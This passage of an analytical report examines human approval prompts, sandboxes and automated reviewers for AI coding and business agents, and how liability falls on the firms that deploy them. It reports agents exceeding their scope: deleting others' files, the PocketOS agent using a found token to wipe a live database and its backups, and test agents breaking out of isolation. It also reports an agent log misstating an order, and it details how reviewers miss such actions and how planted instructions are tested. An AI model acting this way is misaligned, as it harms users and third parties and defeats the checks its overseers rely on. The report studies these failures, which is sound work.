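| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 requests | 45% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 people outside software | 7 of 18 requests | 60% |
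| Hossain and colleagues, combined effect stated | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 requests | 76% |

The table is consistent with people catching more harm when they have reason to expect it, but doesn't prove this, because the experiments also differ in their tasks, participants and severity of harm. Daily work with an agent mostly resembles Anthropic's set-up, with a long run of harmless prompts and a rare bad one. A firm whose staff answer dozens of prompts a day shouldn't assume a catch rate of 60% unless it has measured one.

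### Single prompts and whole plans

Approval rates are a poor guide to how much harm human approvers catch, because most of the actions they are asked to approve are harmless. Anthropic reported in March that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and by August the figure was 97%. Users may have become less careful, the agent may have behaved better, or Anthropic may have changed how it counted.

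The contrast with plans, 39% of which users reject, is more informative. What users are shown may partly explain it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, finds that most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, while plans and side-by-side views of file changes give the reviewer far more information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. The same paper examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information.

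The 39% shows that users read plans, but not that they would notice a harmful step in one. Users reject plans because they want a different approach or forgot to mention something, and rejecting a plan wastes very little work. People who ask for a plan have also already decided to think about the task.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing this in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*. They tested four forms of oversight with 48 participants, using agents that operate live websites. The agents took problematic actions less often with the plan-based forms, but participants did not become correspondingly better at stopping a problematic action once it was visible. A plan seems to prevent some errors at the outset but to protect much less against mistakes in carrying it out, such as the refund agent's scrambled account numbers. Some developers still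 treat a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), an interview study of 17 developers cited by Mitchell and colleagues.

Letting people set rules in advance worked badly in Yan's experiment. Before the simulated day began, one group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who reviewed every action. They had chosen "ask" for 81% of their rules, and when the agent asked about an overreach action, they approved it two times out of three. Yan added participants to this group late in recruitment, so people weren't assigned to the groups purely at random.

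### How automation weakens its supervisors

Approval fatigue can set in within a single session. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) describes a slower problem. When a machine takes over routine work, its operator gets less practice and loses track of what the machine is doing. The operator still has to step in when the machine fails, which takes more skill than the routine work did. A more capable machine therefore leaves its operator less prepared to step in. A clerk who used to key in refunds by hand might notice that an account number looks wrong. After a year of clicking "approve", the same clerk might miss it, and a clerk hired during that year would never have learned to spot it.

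Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents make this worse, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than its user can read them, so users fall back on quick judgements, such as trusting an explanation because it is fluent. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers may treat user approval as a sign of success when they train the next model. If tired users approve whatever is confident and easy to skim, training will favour agents that produce more output of that kind, which makes careful review even harder.

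The feedback loop is a hypothesis that nobody has measured in deployed agents. The evidence that using agents erodes skill is fairly weak. Mitchell and colleagues rely largely on research into other kinds of automation, early findings about people who write essays with AI, and developers' accounts of their own work. The interviews in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) describe people clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews under time pressure, which seems more like fatigue and haste than lost skill.

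Dissanayake and colleagues do show that skill matters. Beginners resolved 16.7% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers 57.1%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so if programmers do lose their skills, practice at supervising agents may not make up for it. Alertness faded quickly. Participants resolved half of the hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a single correct task came in between. People supervising an agent that rarely fails visibly therefore get few reminders to pay attention.

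### Better reviewers or fewer reviews

Mitchell and colleagues propose ways for firms to support reviewers. Their proposals for developers include offering batch review and making users record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. Deployers would schedule breaks, rotate staff between tasks and have people regularly do the underlying work without AI. They would also separate the reviewer's job from the jobs of people who benefit from quick approvals. Passi and Singh (2026) make a similar argument in *The Oversight Fallacy*, based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. According to the Social Science Research Council's summary, they argue that oversight shouldn't rest on individual users, who can intervene usefully only if they know enough about the system, can see what it does and can really control its actions.

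Better tools alone may help approvers less than hoped. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of 12 people each with an agent that browses the web. In the first, one participant's agent added garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order. The agent's log listed three added items but the cart held two, and the participant believed the log. The researchers eventually built a screen that helped people find errors faster, but it did not meaningfully improve their accuracy, and people who missed an error were more confident than before. Mitchell and colleagues accept that tools are not enough, so half of their proposals concern how firms organise the work.

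The vendors' remedy is to ask people less often and let an automated reviewer check the other actions. Anthropic justifies this by comparing the automated reviewer with a typical user. In March it conceded that auto mode, which missed 17% of a small set of real unauthorised actions, is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. Mitchell and colleagues have in mind a human reviewer with training, breaks and time to think. None of these experiments followed such a reviewer through a full day of mostly harmless prompts, so the main point of disagreement remains untested.

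The two remedies overlap, since grouping actions and letting an agent do low-risk work alone both reduce the number of prompts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports growing support for a mixture in which the amount of human review depends on the stakes and the length of the task. But fewer prompts don't necessarily make people attentive. For a third group in Yan's experiment, a model approved eight harmless actions and passed the other ten, including all seven overreach actions, to the participants. They blocked 53.9% of the overreach actions, no better than the people who answered all 18 prompts. Both groups had so few prompts, though, that there was little fatigue to reduce.

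A firm can measure how many errors its own reviewers catch. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output and using the misses to trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. The furniture retailer could add fake refunds with wrong account numbers to the clerk's queue, and about 100 of them would measure the catch rate to within ten percentage points. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results against staff. The tests may also train reviewers. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants saw how their first three solutions had done before they started the next three, and the share of hidden defects they resolved rose from 28% to 51%, though some of that improvement probably came from practice alone.

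Better review also costs more. In Hossain and colleagues' study, reviewers took a median of 33 seconds per decision with the screen that stated the combined effect and 16 seconds with a conventional prompt. At $90 an hour, the extra time costs about $0.42. If the expected loss per action is $5, as in the earlier example, and the higher catch rate carried over to real work, the better screen would prevent another $1.54 of harm per review. A firm that bears 20% of the loss would save only $0.31 of that, so it would keep the conventional prompt. It would need to bear about 27% of the loss to break even, and more if it counted the cost of refusing additional harmless actions.

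## Sandboxes and automated reviewers as substitutes for approval

Claude Code and Codex replace most approval prompts with an automated reviewer and a sandbox in which the agent works without asking anyone. Published miss rates for these reviewers range from under 10% to over 90%, depending mostly on the kind of mistake tested.

### How a sandbox works

Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts the shell commands the agent runs. According to Anthropic's documentation, a command can by default read most files on the computer but can change files only in the folder where the agent is working. Network traffic has to pass through a program outside the sandbox, which allows connections only to approved sites. The operating system enforces both limits, so they also cover any program the command starts, and they apply regardless of what the agent is trying to do.

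Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) treats both the network limit and the file limit as necessary. Without the network limit, an agent that had gone wrong could send a user's passwords to a stranger. It could also give itself network access by altering the computer's settings if there were no file limit.

When a command tries to reach a site that isn't on the list of allowed sites, the operating system blocks the connection and Claude Code notifies the user, who can refuse, allow it once or allow it permanently. Permanent permission widens the sandbox for later tasks too.

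Sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use. At that rate, an engineer who used to answer 50 prompts a day would answer eight. The figure doesn't measure accidents, and other companies may see a smaller reduction. Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland report in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* that sandboxed agents in the coding tool Cursor stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones.

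Some evidence suggests that sandboxes would also prevent real losses. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI on a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted users' files. This happened most often in full access mode, with neither a sandbox nor an automated reviewer, when the model deleted the user's home directory by mistake while setting up a temporary one. A sandbox that allowed changes only in the project folder would have blocked the deletion. A handful of reports isn't enough to estimate how often such accidents happen.

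The built-in sandbox covers only shell commands, not tools such as Claude Code's own file editor. For unattended work, Anthropic therefore recommends running the whole program inside a stronger boundary, such as a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system). Even there, an agent can damage any project it has permission to edit and, if it has network access, leak data it can read. Isolation can also fail, as it did in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a supposedly isolated test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

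### From 10,000 actions to three questions

In Codex, the automated reviewer evaluates the agent's requests to go outside the sandbox. OpenAI's *Sandbox* distinguishes the technical boundary from the approval policy, which determines when the agent must stop and ask before crossing it. Turning on Auto-review leaves the boundary unchanged and only replaces the person who answers these requests with the automated reviewer.

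When the agent asks to do something outside the sandbox, the reviewer reads a shortened record of the session, including the user's messages and the results of earlier commands. It can look up missing facts but rarely does. It then approves or refuses the action and gives a reason.

The 10,000 actions in the snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues break down as follows:

| Stage | Actions |
|---|---|
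| Proposed by the agent | 10,000 |
| Ran inside the sandbox with no review | 9,280 |
| Went to the automated reviewer | 720 |
| Approved by the reviewer | 713 |
| Refused, after which the agent found a safer way to continue | 4 |
| Refused, after which the agent stopped and asked the user | 3 |

With manual approval, the user would have faced 240 times as many questions. Trębacz and colleagues note that the ratios depend on the work and on how a firm sets up its sandbox. The numbers also don't measure errors. Some of the 713 approvals may have been mistakes, and nothing examined the other 9,280 actions individually. Skipping that check is mostly reasonable for code, because the default sandbox has no network access and confines edits to the project, where a programmer can usually find and undo them.

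According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, when the reviewer refuses an action, Codex tells the agent not to seek the same result by another route, and to find a safer alternative or ask the user. Codex interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. The user can override a refusal for one specific action, but the reviewer checks the action again and can still refuse it if the policy doesn't allow the override. Companies can write part of the policy, so a firm could use the reviewer to enforce a rule on its own employees, which an ordinary approval prompt cannot do.

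### Anthropic's two-stage reviewer

Auto mode in Claude Code does not need a sandbox, though Anthropic recommends one as extra protection for unattended work. Many actions never reach the automated reviewer. Claude Code allows those that can't change anything, such as reading a file, and those that match a narrow rule the user has written. It also allows edits inside the project folder, because the user can inspect them later. The reviewer checks the rest, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere.

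Review has two stages. In the first, a model gives a quick yes or no to each action, with instructions to block if in doubt. Most actions pass. When the model flags an action, it rereads the same record and reasons step by step before deciding. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. The first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second reduced this to 0.4%.

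The second stage also lets through some dangerous actions that the first would have stopped. On a set of real unauthorised actions, the miss rate rose from 6.6% to 17%. Anthropic accepted more than twice as many misses to cut false alarms to about a twentieth. This may well be the right balance for a typical programmer, who would switch off a reviewer that kept raising false alarms. But Anthropic chose it, and its customers and outsiders are the first to bear the losses from the extra misses. Customers can add their own block rules and exceptions, but the basic design stays the same.

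The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, which could make a bad action look acceptable. It also removes the results of earlier commands, which might contain hostile instructions. Without this information, the reviewer can't always trace where a detail came from. If a user asks the agent to cancel a job without giving its number, the reviewer can't distinguish a number the agent looked up from one it invented.

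When the automated reviewer refuses an action, Claude Code receives the reason and tries something safer. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, it asks a person. If it is running where it can't ask anyone, it shuts down instead.

### What the vendors tested

The 17% comes from only 52 actions, of which the reviewer missed about nine. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. All 52 were overeager actions, in which the agent understood the goal but did more than the user would have accepted. Anthropic collected them from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out any harmful action that nobody noticed.

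In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the agent might overwrite part of the project's history, which the request did not authorise. Anthropic had tried to fix this by rewriting the reviewer's instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

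Trębacz and colleagues tested Auto-review on synthetic dangerous actions because OpenAI's real traffic contained too few for a useful test. It caught 90.3% of the overeager cases, which included unintended data transfers and irreversible operations. Anthropic's reviewer caught 83%, but the difference doesn't show that Auto-review is better, because invented cases may be easier to recognise than real ones. Auto-review approved 99.1% of real requests to leave the sandbox, which measures convenience more than safety.

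Both companies also tested their reviewers against deliberate attacks. In April, Auto-review caught 99.3% of OpenAI's synthetic cases of planted instructions. Anthropic later commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, to test whether instructions planted in material that an agent reads could make it harm its user. No attack succeeded against the Claude models with auto mode on, but this was mostly due to the models themselves, since the average success rate without a reviewer was only 0.09%. For GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the rate fell by about 70%, from 19.03% with full access to 5.83% with Auto-review, though the sandbox presumably contributed to the drop. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

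### When the user has not stated the limits

The most informative independent test covers ordinary requests with no attacker. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied the reviewers in three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The researchers gave each agent 128 technical tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files, and recorded what it proposed and whether its reviewer approved. An action counted as out of scope if it affected anything beyond the targets that the benchmark's answer key allowed.

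In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of work tickets but doesn't say whose files. The answer key permits only the user's own. The agent proposes to delete a colleague's files as well, and the reviewer approves.

| Reviewer | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
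| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

Codex blocked 7% of the out-of-scope actions and, as the last column shows, 10% of the authorised ones, so its refusals did not indicate which actions were out of scope. Yang and colleagues found no statistically significant evidence that any of the three reviewers could distinguish out-of-scope actions from authorised ones.

Using stronger models from the same companies as reviewers did not solve the problem. In Codex and Qwen Code, they missed about as many out-of-scope actions as the original reviewers. In Claude Code, misses fell from ten to one, but only because the stronger model declined to give a verdict in the second stage, which the product treats as a refusal. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, false alarms rose from 23 to 134. Giving the reviewers more information about the files and jobs did not reduce misses overall.

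What helped was telling the reviewer what the user would allow. In 132 of the 143 out-of-scope cases, the action broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. Yang and colleagues added a short statement of scope to each request, for example that the agent could delete only files belonging to a named person and project. They then resubmitted the same actions. Misses fell from between 67% and 92% to between 8% and 26%, and false alarms fell to 2% or 3%. (The starting range differs from the table because the reviewers don't always give the same answer. Claude Code's missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions in three rounds.)

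Once the rules were explicit, more information did help. In a common test across nine models, the miss rate fell from 9% with the scope statement alone to 2% when the reviewer could also read the results of earlier commands. Anthropic withholds those results from its reviewer to protect it from planted instructions. It also found that the reviewer was worse at catching overeager actions when it could read both the results and the agent's own messages. The better choice probably depends on whether a firm worries more about attackers or about its agent picking the wrong target.

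The scope statements had an even larger effect on the agents themselves. With the original requests, 91 of 384 runs ended with out-of-scope changes. When the agents repeated the tasks with the scope spelled out, none proposed an out-of-scope action. A firm may therefore gain more from writing better instructions than from buying a better reviewer.

Yang and colleagues took their statements from the answer key, so each one was complete and correct. Real users would find this harder, because they would have to think of the rule in advance, and they often leave it out because it seems too obvious to mention. An approval prompt has an advantage, since the user knows whose files the agent may delete and could apply that knowledge on seeing the colleague's name. But Yang and colleagues didn't ask people to judge these actions, and many users might have clicked "approve" anyway.

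### Why the miss rates differ so much

An earlier independent test found an even higher miss rate. Ji, Li and colleagues ran Claude Code's auto mode on the same 128 tasks in April, and it missed 81% of the actions that went too far (*Measuring the Permission Gate*, 2026). Over a third of all the actions they examined were of a kind that auto mode allows without review. When actions that went too far did reach the reviewer, it missed 70% of them.

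| Reviewer and date | What it had to catch | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, April | Synthetic overeager actions | 10% |
| Claude Code, August | One clearly dangerous command per session | 11% |
| Claude Code, March | Real overeager actions that somebody noticed | 17% |
| Claude Code, April | Actions beyond the limits of a vague request | 81% |
| Three products, November | Actions beyond the limits of a vague request | 54% to 93% |
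| Three products, November | The same actions with the limits spelled out | 8% to 26% |

The second row is the 89% catch rate from Anthropic's experiment with paid testers. It is compatible with the November results because the two tests measure different things. A reviewer can identify a clearly dangerous command from its text, but not a routine deletion that is wrong only because it breaks a rule nobody wrote down. The models and product versions also changed between March and November, but that can't explain much of the gap, because misses on the same actions fell sharply once the reviewers had the rules.

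A firm's miss rate therefore depends on its mix of errors. Suppose 90% of the harmful actions by a firm's agents are plainly dangerous, and the reviewer misses 11% of those. The other 10% have the wrong target, and the reviewer misses 54% of them, as Claude Code's does. It would then miss about 15% overall. If the mix were half and half, it would miss about a third. Neither vendor publishes its customers' mix, which surely varies. Both vendors' headline figures are probably too optimistic for firms whose agents work from short, vague requests.

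An automated reviewer can still be worth having. In the earlier example, with an expected loss of $5 per action, a reviewer that caught only 46% of harmful actions would reduce the expected loss by $2.30 per action. A firm that bore 20% of the loss would save $0.46, and Anthropic describes the extra computing per action as small, so few firms will find it cheaper to run with no check at all. Writing down what an agent may do takes staff time, however, and a firm that bears little of the loss has less reason to spend it.

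### Mistakes inside the limits

A sandbox does not check whether the actions inside it are correct. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, gave coding agents 2,208 instructions of varying vagueness, each in an isolated container with restricted network access. Among the runs in which the agent acted, between 55.8% and 67.8% affected the wrong target or went further than necessary. The containers protected everything outside them but did not prevent these errors inside. The agents were barely less likely to act when the wording signalled a shared or live system, where a mistake would spread.

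Ji and colleagues cite a real case from 2026 with the same pattern. An agent at the software company PocketOS was reportedly working on a task meant for a test environment when it deleted the company's live database and its backups. The deletion disrupted car-rental businesses that relied on the software.

The furniture retailer's refund agent needs access to the payment system, so any usable sandbox must allow it. When the agent transfers $200 to a scrambled account number, it is using an approved tool for an approved purpose. The network limit can't prevent this error, because the right and wrong payments go to the same bank. An automated reviewer might not catch it either, because if it works like Anthropic's, it isn't given the form in which the customer typed the correct number. A reviewer given the form could compare the two numbers, but only if it didn't misread the form as the agent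 did.

Checks built for a particular kind of action may do better. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes simulated tasks in which an agent sent money to a placeholder instead of a real account number, and sent an invitation to an invented email address. An automatic check against a list of approved recipients flagged both. The same list caused most of the false alarms, because users had often named a legitimate recipient only in their request. The retailer would face a similar problem, because most of its refunds go to accounts it has never paid before.

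A $500 limit on each refund would have stopped the $4,000 payment to the caterer but not a typical $200 refund. A $10,000 limit on total transfers per weekend would have reduced the misdirected money from $60,000 to $10,000, but it would also have delayed some correct refunds until Monday.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes another option for code: a system that runs each command in a sandbox, shows the reviewer what it changed, and then either keeps the result or restores the previous state. This helps with commands whose text doesn't reveal what they will do, such as the earlier "python3 setup.py". Harmful outcomes occurred in 6.7% of tasks, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% for six existing systems. But Wu and colleagues disable outgoing network access, because restoring a sandbox can't undo anything that has left it. The retailer therefore couldn't use this method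 to reverse a bank transfer or an email sent to the wrong customer.

This may be why vendors have kept human approval as the default for some business tools. Claude can send, reply to and forward Gmail messages, and 9to5Google reported in August 2026 that it asks first unless the user turns approval off. On Team and Enterprise plans, the account's owners decide whether members may turn it off. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* describes a similar default, which the agent's builder can change, for agents that can change data in a company's apps. With these tools, the customer decides whether to remove human approval, so an injured third party would have reason to seek compensation from the customer first.

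## When the firm that deploys an agent is liable

Someone harmed by a firm's agent can seek compensation from the firm for what the agent told them, an employee's mistake, the firm's own carelessness, or the breach of a duty that the firm could not pass to anyone else. Few cases about AI have reached the courts, so lawyers argue mostly from older cases about people and ordinary machines.

| Route | What the claimant must prove | How human approval matters |
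|---|---|---|
| Negligent misrepresentation | The firm carelessly gave false information, and the claimant relied on it and lost money | A reviewer might have corrected the message |
| Vicarious liability | An employee committed a wrong, such as negligence, while doing the job | A careless approver can be that employee |
| Negligence | A duty of care, a breach, and a foreseeable loss that the breach caused | Leaving out approval may be the breach |
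| Non-delegable duty | The firm owed the claimant a special duty, and a contractor or supplier failed in carrying it out | It may prevent harm but rarely changes who pays |

### What an agent tells a customer

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt looked for a flight to the funeral on Air Canada's website, where a chatbot said to book at full fare and apply for the bereavement discount afterwards. Air Canada refused the discount because its policy required customers to apply before flying. Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal and won C$650.88 in damages in 2024 (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*).

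According to the Canadian law firm Lerners, the tribunal found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, that its chatbot gave him untrue or misleading information, that the airline was negligent because it did not take reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate, and that Moffatt lost money by relying on the information. Air Canada had argued that Moffatt should have followed a link to the correct policy, and that it was not liable for information from a representative, including a chatbot. The tribunal called the second argument a "remarkable submission" because it treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity.

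*Moffatt v. Air Canada* is a weak precedent. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (2024), the legal scholar Steve Hedley called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the ruling as a small step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools. The case also involved a chatbot that only gave information, while an agent can move money or delete files.

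The reasoning would still help some of the furniture retailer's customers. Suppose the customer with the cracked chair gets an email from the refund agent falsely saying that the $200 has arrived. Relying on the email, the customer pays a bill, goes overdrawn and incurs the $35 fee. The retailer probably owes the customer that $35. If the agent had closed the claim without sending a message, the customer would need another argument. The caterer never received a message, so it can't use this reasoning to recover the lost booking.

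The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce expects English courts to reach similar results. According to A&O Shearman, a court is likely to treat a chatbot's statement as the firm's own if the firm presents the chatbot as communicating with its authority. This is less likely if the firm makes clear that the output is AI-generated and that nobody has reviewed it. A disclaimer costs far less than a reviewer, so a firm worried only about misstatements has little reason to pay for human review. If the agent also makes payments, a disclaimer will not recover money sent to the wrong recipient.

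Reviewing an AI's output before publication can make a firm easier to sue for defamation, but it can also make more defences available. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports the Taskforce's view that a firm is more likely to count as the publisher of a defamatory statement if it manually reviewed the output beforehand. However, Burges Salmon notes that several common defences are unavailable for wholly AI-generated statements that no human has reviewed.

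### Liability for other people's mistakes

In England, vicarious liability can't arise from an AI system's own failures, because software is not a legal person. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) suggests that US courts could plausibly extend employers' liability to AI agents that act for designers or users. If they did, removing the clerk would not reduce the retailer's liability, because a court would treat the agent's mistakes much like an employee's.

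English claimants can still look for an employee whose earlier carelessness led to the harm. Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, notes that a firm can be vicariously liable when someone's negligence leads to harm from AI. At the retailer, that employee could be the manager who turned approval off without testing the agent. The claimant would have to prove that the manager's decision was careless, which will often be harder than proving that a clerk approved a payment without reading it.

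A non-delegable duty avoids this problem. An organisation that owes one stays liable if it hands an integral part of its work to somebody else who does it negligently. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026) explain in *What's new in the UKJT's final legal statement on civil liability* that such duties are rare and that the leading English case is *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013). Hospitals owe them to patients and employers owe them to staff, and they may also arise in schools, prisons and care homes.

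The Taskforce gives the example of an NHS Trust, a public hospital operator, that buys an AI diagnostic tool. If a defect in the tool harms a patient, the Trust can't escape liability by blaming the developer. According to A&O Shearman, it could be liable even if it had taken all reasonable steps to keep patients safe. It could then ask a court to make the developer contribute. Having a radiologist approve every scan might prevent the injury, but the Trust would still owe compensation for errors the radiologist missed. It therefore has good reason to pay for a check that works. The furniture retailer almost certainly owes no such duty to strangers whose accounts it pays by mistake.

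### Careless deployment

An outsider such as the caterer would sue mainly in negligence. Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted the Taskforce's final statement on liability for AI harms, published on 7 July 2026. It covers unintended harm under the private law of England and Wales, and excludes data protection and public authorities' use of AI. The statement does not bind any court, and Mills & Reeve's *UKJT issues final legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes the Taskforce's warning that it is not legal advice. English judges will probably still take it seriously, because a senior judge, Sir Geoffrey Vos, chairs the Taskforce and there are few cases to follow.

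The Taskforce considers it "highly likely" that a developer, a deployer or both would be liable for harm that an AI causes autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* also quotes the factors this depends on: the AI's capabilities and limitations, its autonomy, and how much supervision somebody exercised or should have exercised over it. A firm that lets its agent act alone therefore can't rely on having taken no part in the decision, because a court can ask whether it should have been supervising the agent.

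This only helps the caterer if it can first establish that the retailer owed it a duty of care to avoid causing purely economic loss. A&O Shearman, discussing developers, notes that English courts are very reluctant to find a duty to an indeterminate class of people. Anyone with a bank account could receive a misdirected refund. The claim could fail on this point before the court considered whether a clerk should have approved the payment.

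If the firm owed a duty, the court compares its conduct with that of a reasonable firm in the same position. Mandagere lists questions courts will often need to examine, including how the firm chose and tested the AI and whether it was reasonable to use AI at all. The claimant doesn't have to build the case around the missing approval step. In the refund example, a good lawyer would start with the lack of an alert for bounced payments. Most of the misdirected transfers bounced, so an alert would have exposed the problem on Friday night at almost no cost.

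*Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that PocketOS had given its coding agent explicit safety rules, but the agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the company's database in about nine seconds. The cloud platform did not require confirmation. A customer who sued PocketOS could fault it for not requiring human approval, for leaving such a powerful token where an agent could read it, and for keeping the backups where the same command would delete them.

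A court may also infer carelessness from the accident itself. Anat Lior, a law professor quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, gives the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light, where a judge could find fault without examining the software. A court might draw a similar inference in the refund example, where 300 payments went through to strangers' accounts in one weekend and others bounced.

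### Blaming the agent

Air Canada argued unsuccessfully that its chatbot was responsible for itself. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no example of a defendant who had succeeded with such a defence. California banned it anyway through AB 316, now Civil Code section 1714.46, which took effect in January 2026. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed somebody may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

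The ban is narrow. The final law expressly allows defendants to present evidence relevant to causation, foreseeability or other people's fault, and it leaves the claimant's burden of proof unchanged. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had objected that an early version might stop defendants from presenting any evidence about an AI system, even if it was relevant to those issues.

If the caterer sued in California, AB 316 would prevent the retailer from arguing that it was not responsible because the agent had scrambled the digits by itself. That argument had never succeeded, and the retailer would still have more promising ones. It could argue that nobody would have expected a small change to a web form to have this effect, that the bank's decision to freeze the account caused the lost booking, or that whoever changed the form should share the blame. A firm can therefore recast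 much of what it might say about its agent's autonomy as an argument about foreseeability.

English law reaches a similar position by analogy with children. A child's decision usually doesn't break the chain of causation between an adult's carelessness and the harm, even if the child acted deliberately. According to Mandagere, the Taskforce compares an autonomous AI with a child in this respect. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers (APIL) had warned during the consultation that injured people could be left without redress if an AI's decision did break the chain.

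Arguing that the harm was unforeseeable is therefore the better defence for deployers, but it is getting weaker. Anthropic has reported that its automated reviewer misses 17% of real overeager actions, and independent tests found higher miss rates when requests were vague. A firm that uses such a product can hardly claim it could not foresee that the agent might exceed its instructions and get past the reviewer. The Taskforce's test refers to acts "of the kind in question", so the exact mistake need not be foreseeable. Each widely reported incident adds to the kinds of harm that a firm ought to expect.

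US regulators have also started to reject the idea that agents are independent. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, spoke about agents at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, quotes his objection that if somebody tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. Ferguson also said that audit trails "tell the real story". By then the FTC was reportedly turning its attention to recent incidents, and within days news outlets reported that it had opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator METR.

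As Brinsa points out, no rule, statute or court decision backs Ferguson's remarks. They also fit some incidents better than others. The PocketOS agent broke its written rules, although it used only access that the company had left available to it. Even if the FTC adopts Ferguson's view, enforcing it wouldn't give the caterer a right to sue.

### Is it careless to remove human approval?

Official guidance gives claimants a good starting point for arguing that a firm failed to take reasonable care. IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes and irreversible actions. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), a government cyber-security agency, advised in August 2026 that people should review, approve and monitor agents' actions, especially those that may affect other users or outside services. According to Mandagere, the Taskforce regards industry guidance as a "useful yardstick" for reasonable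 care.

The Taskforce goes further for professionals such as lawyers and doctors. In A&O Shearman's summary, they are likely to be negligent if they fail to put a "human in the loop" to oversee an AI system's outputs. This view does not readily extend to ordinary firms, because a lawyer checking a document before sending it to a client is doing a very different task from a programmer answering dozens of prompts about shell commands.

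A vendor's advice may be more damaging in court. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. If a firm lets Claude Code alter its live database without such a review and customers lose their records, the customers' lawyers will quote that recommendation. The firm would have to explain why it replaced human review with Anthropic's automated check when Anthropic had advised keeping the human review.

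A firm's best defence for removing human approval is the evidence that people stop few dangerous commands. Anthropic's paid testers stopped 13.6% of the planted commands, and its automated reviewer stopped 89%. On those figures, a firm that replaces inattentive approvers with an automated reviewer has made its system safer, at least against plainly dangerous commands, so it would be odd to accuse it of a lack of care.

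US courts sometimes decide whether a firm was negligent by comparing costs. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand wrote that a precaution is required if its burden is smaller than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. In the earlier example, a $0.75 review by a habitual approver prevents only $0.68 of expected loss, so omitting it isn't negligent under Hand's test, but omitting a careful review is negligent because it would prevent $3.00. The test includes losses to outsiders, while a firm that expects to bear 20% of the loss counts only $0.60 of that $3.00. Liability for negligence is supposed to make the firm bear the rest, but it can do so only for claims that outsiders can win.

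Common practice also affects the standard of care. An automated reviewer is now the default in Claude Code for many customers, and even before that change, a quarter of interactive sessions started with no approval step. A small software company that accepts the default for routine coding is doing what many competent firms do. A retailer that lets an agent pay strangers unattended is doing something less common, since most of the retailers PYMNTS surveyed don't let their agents take actions at all.

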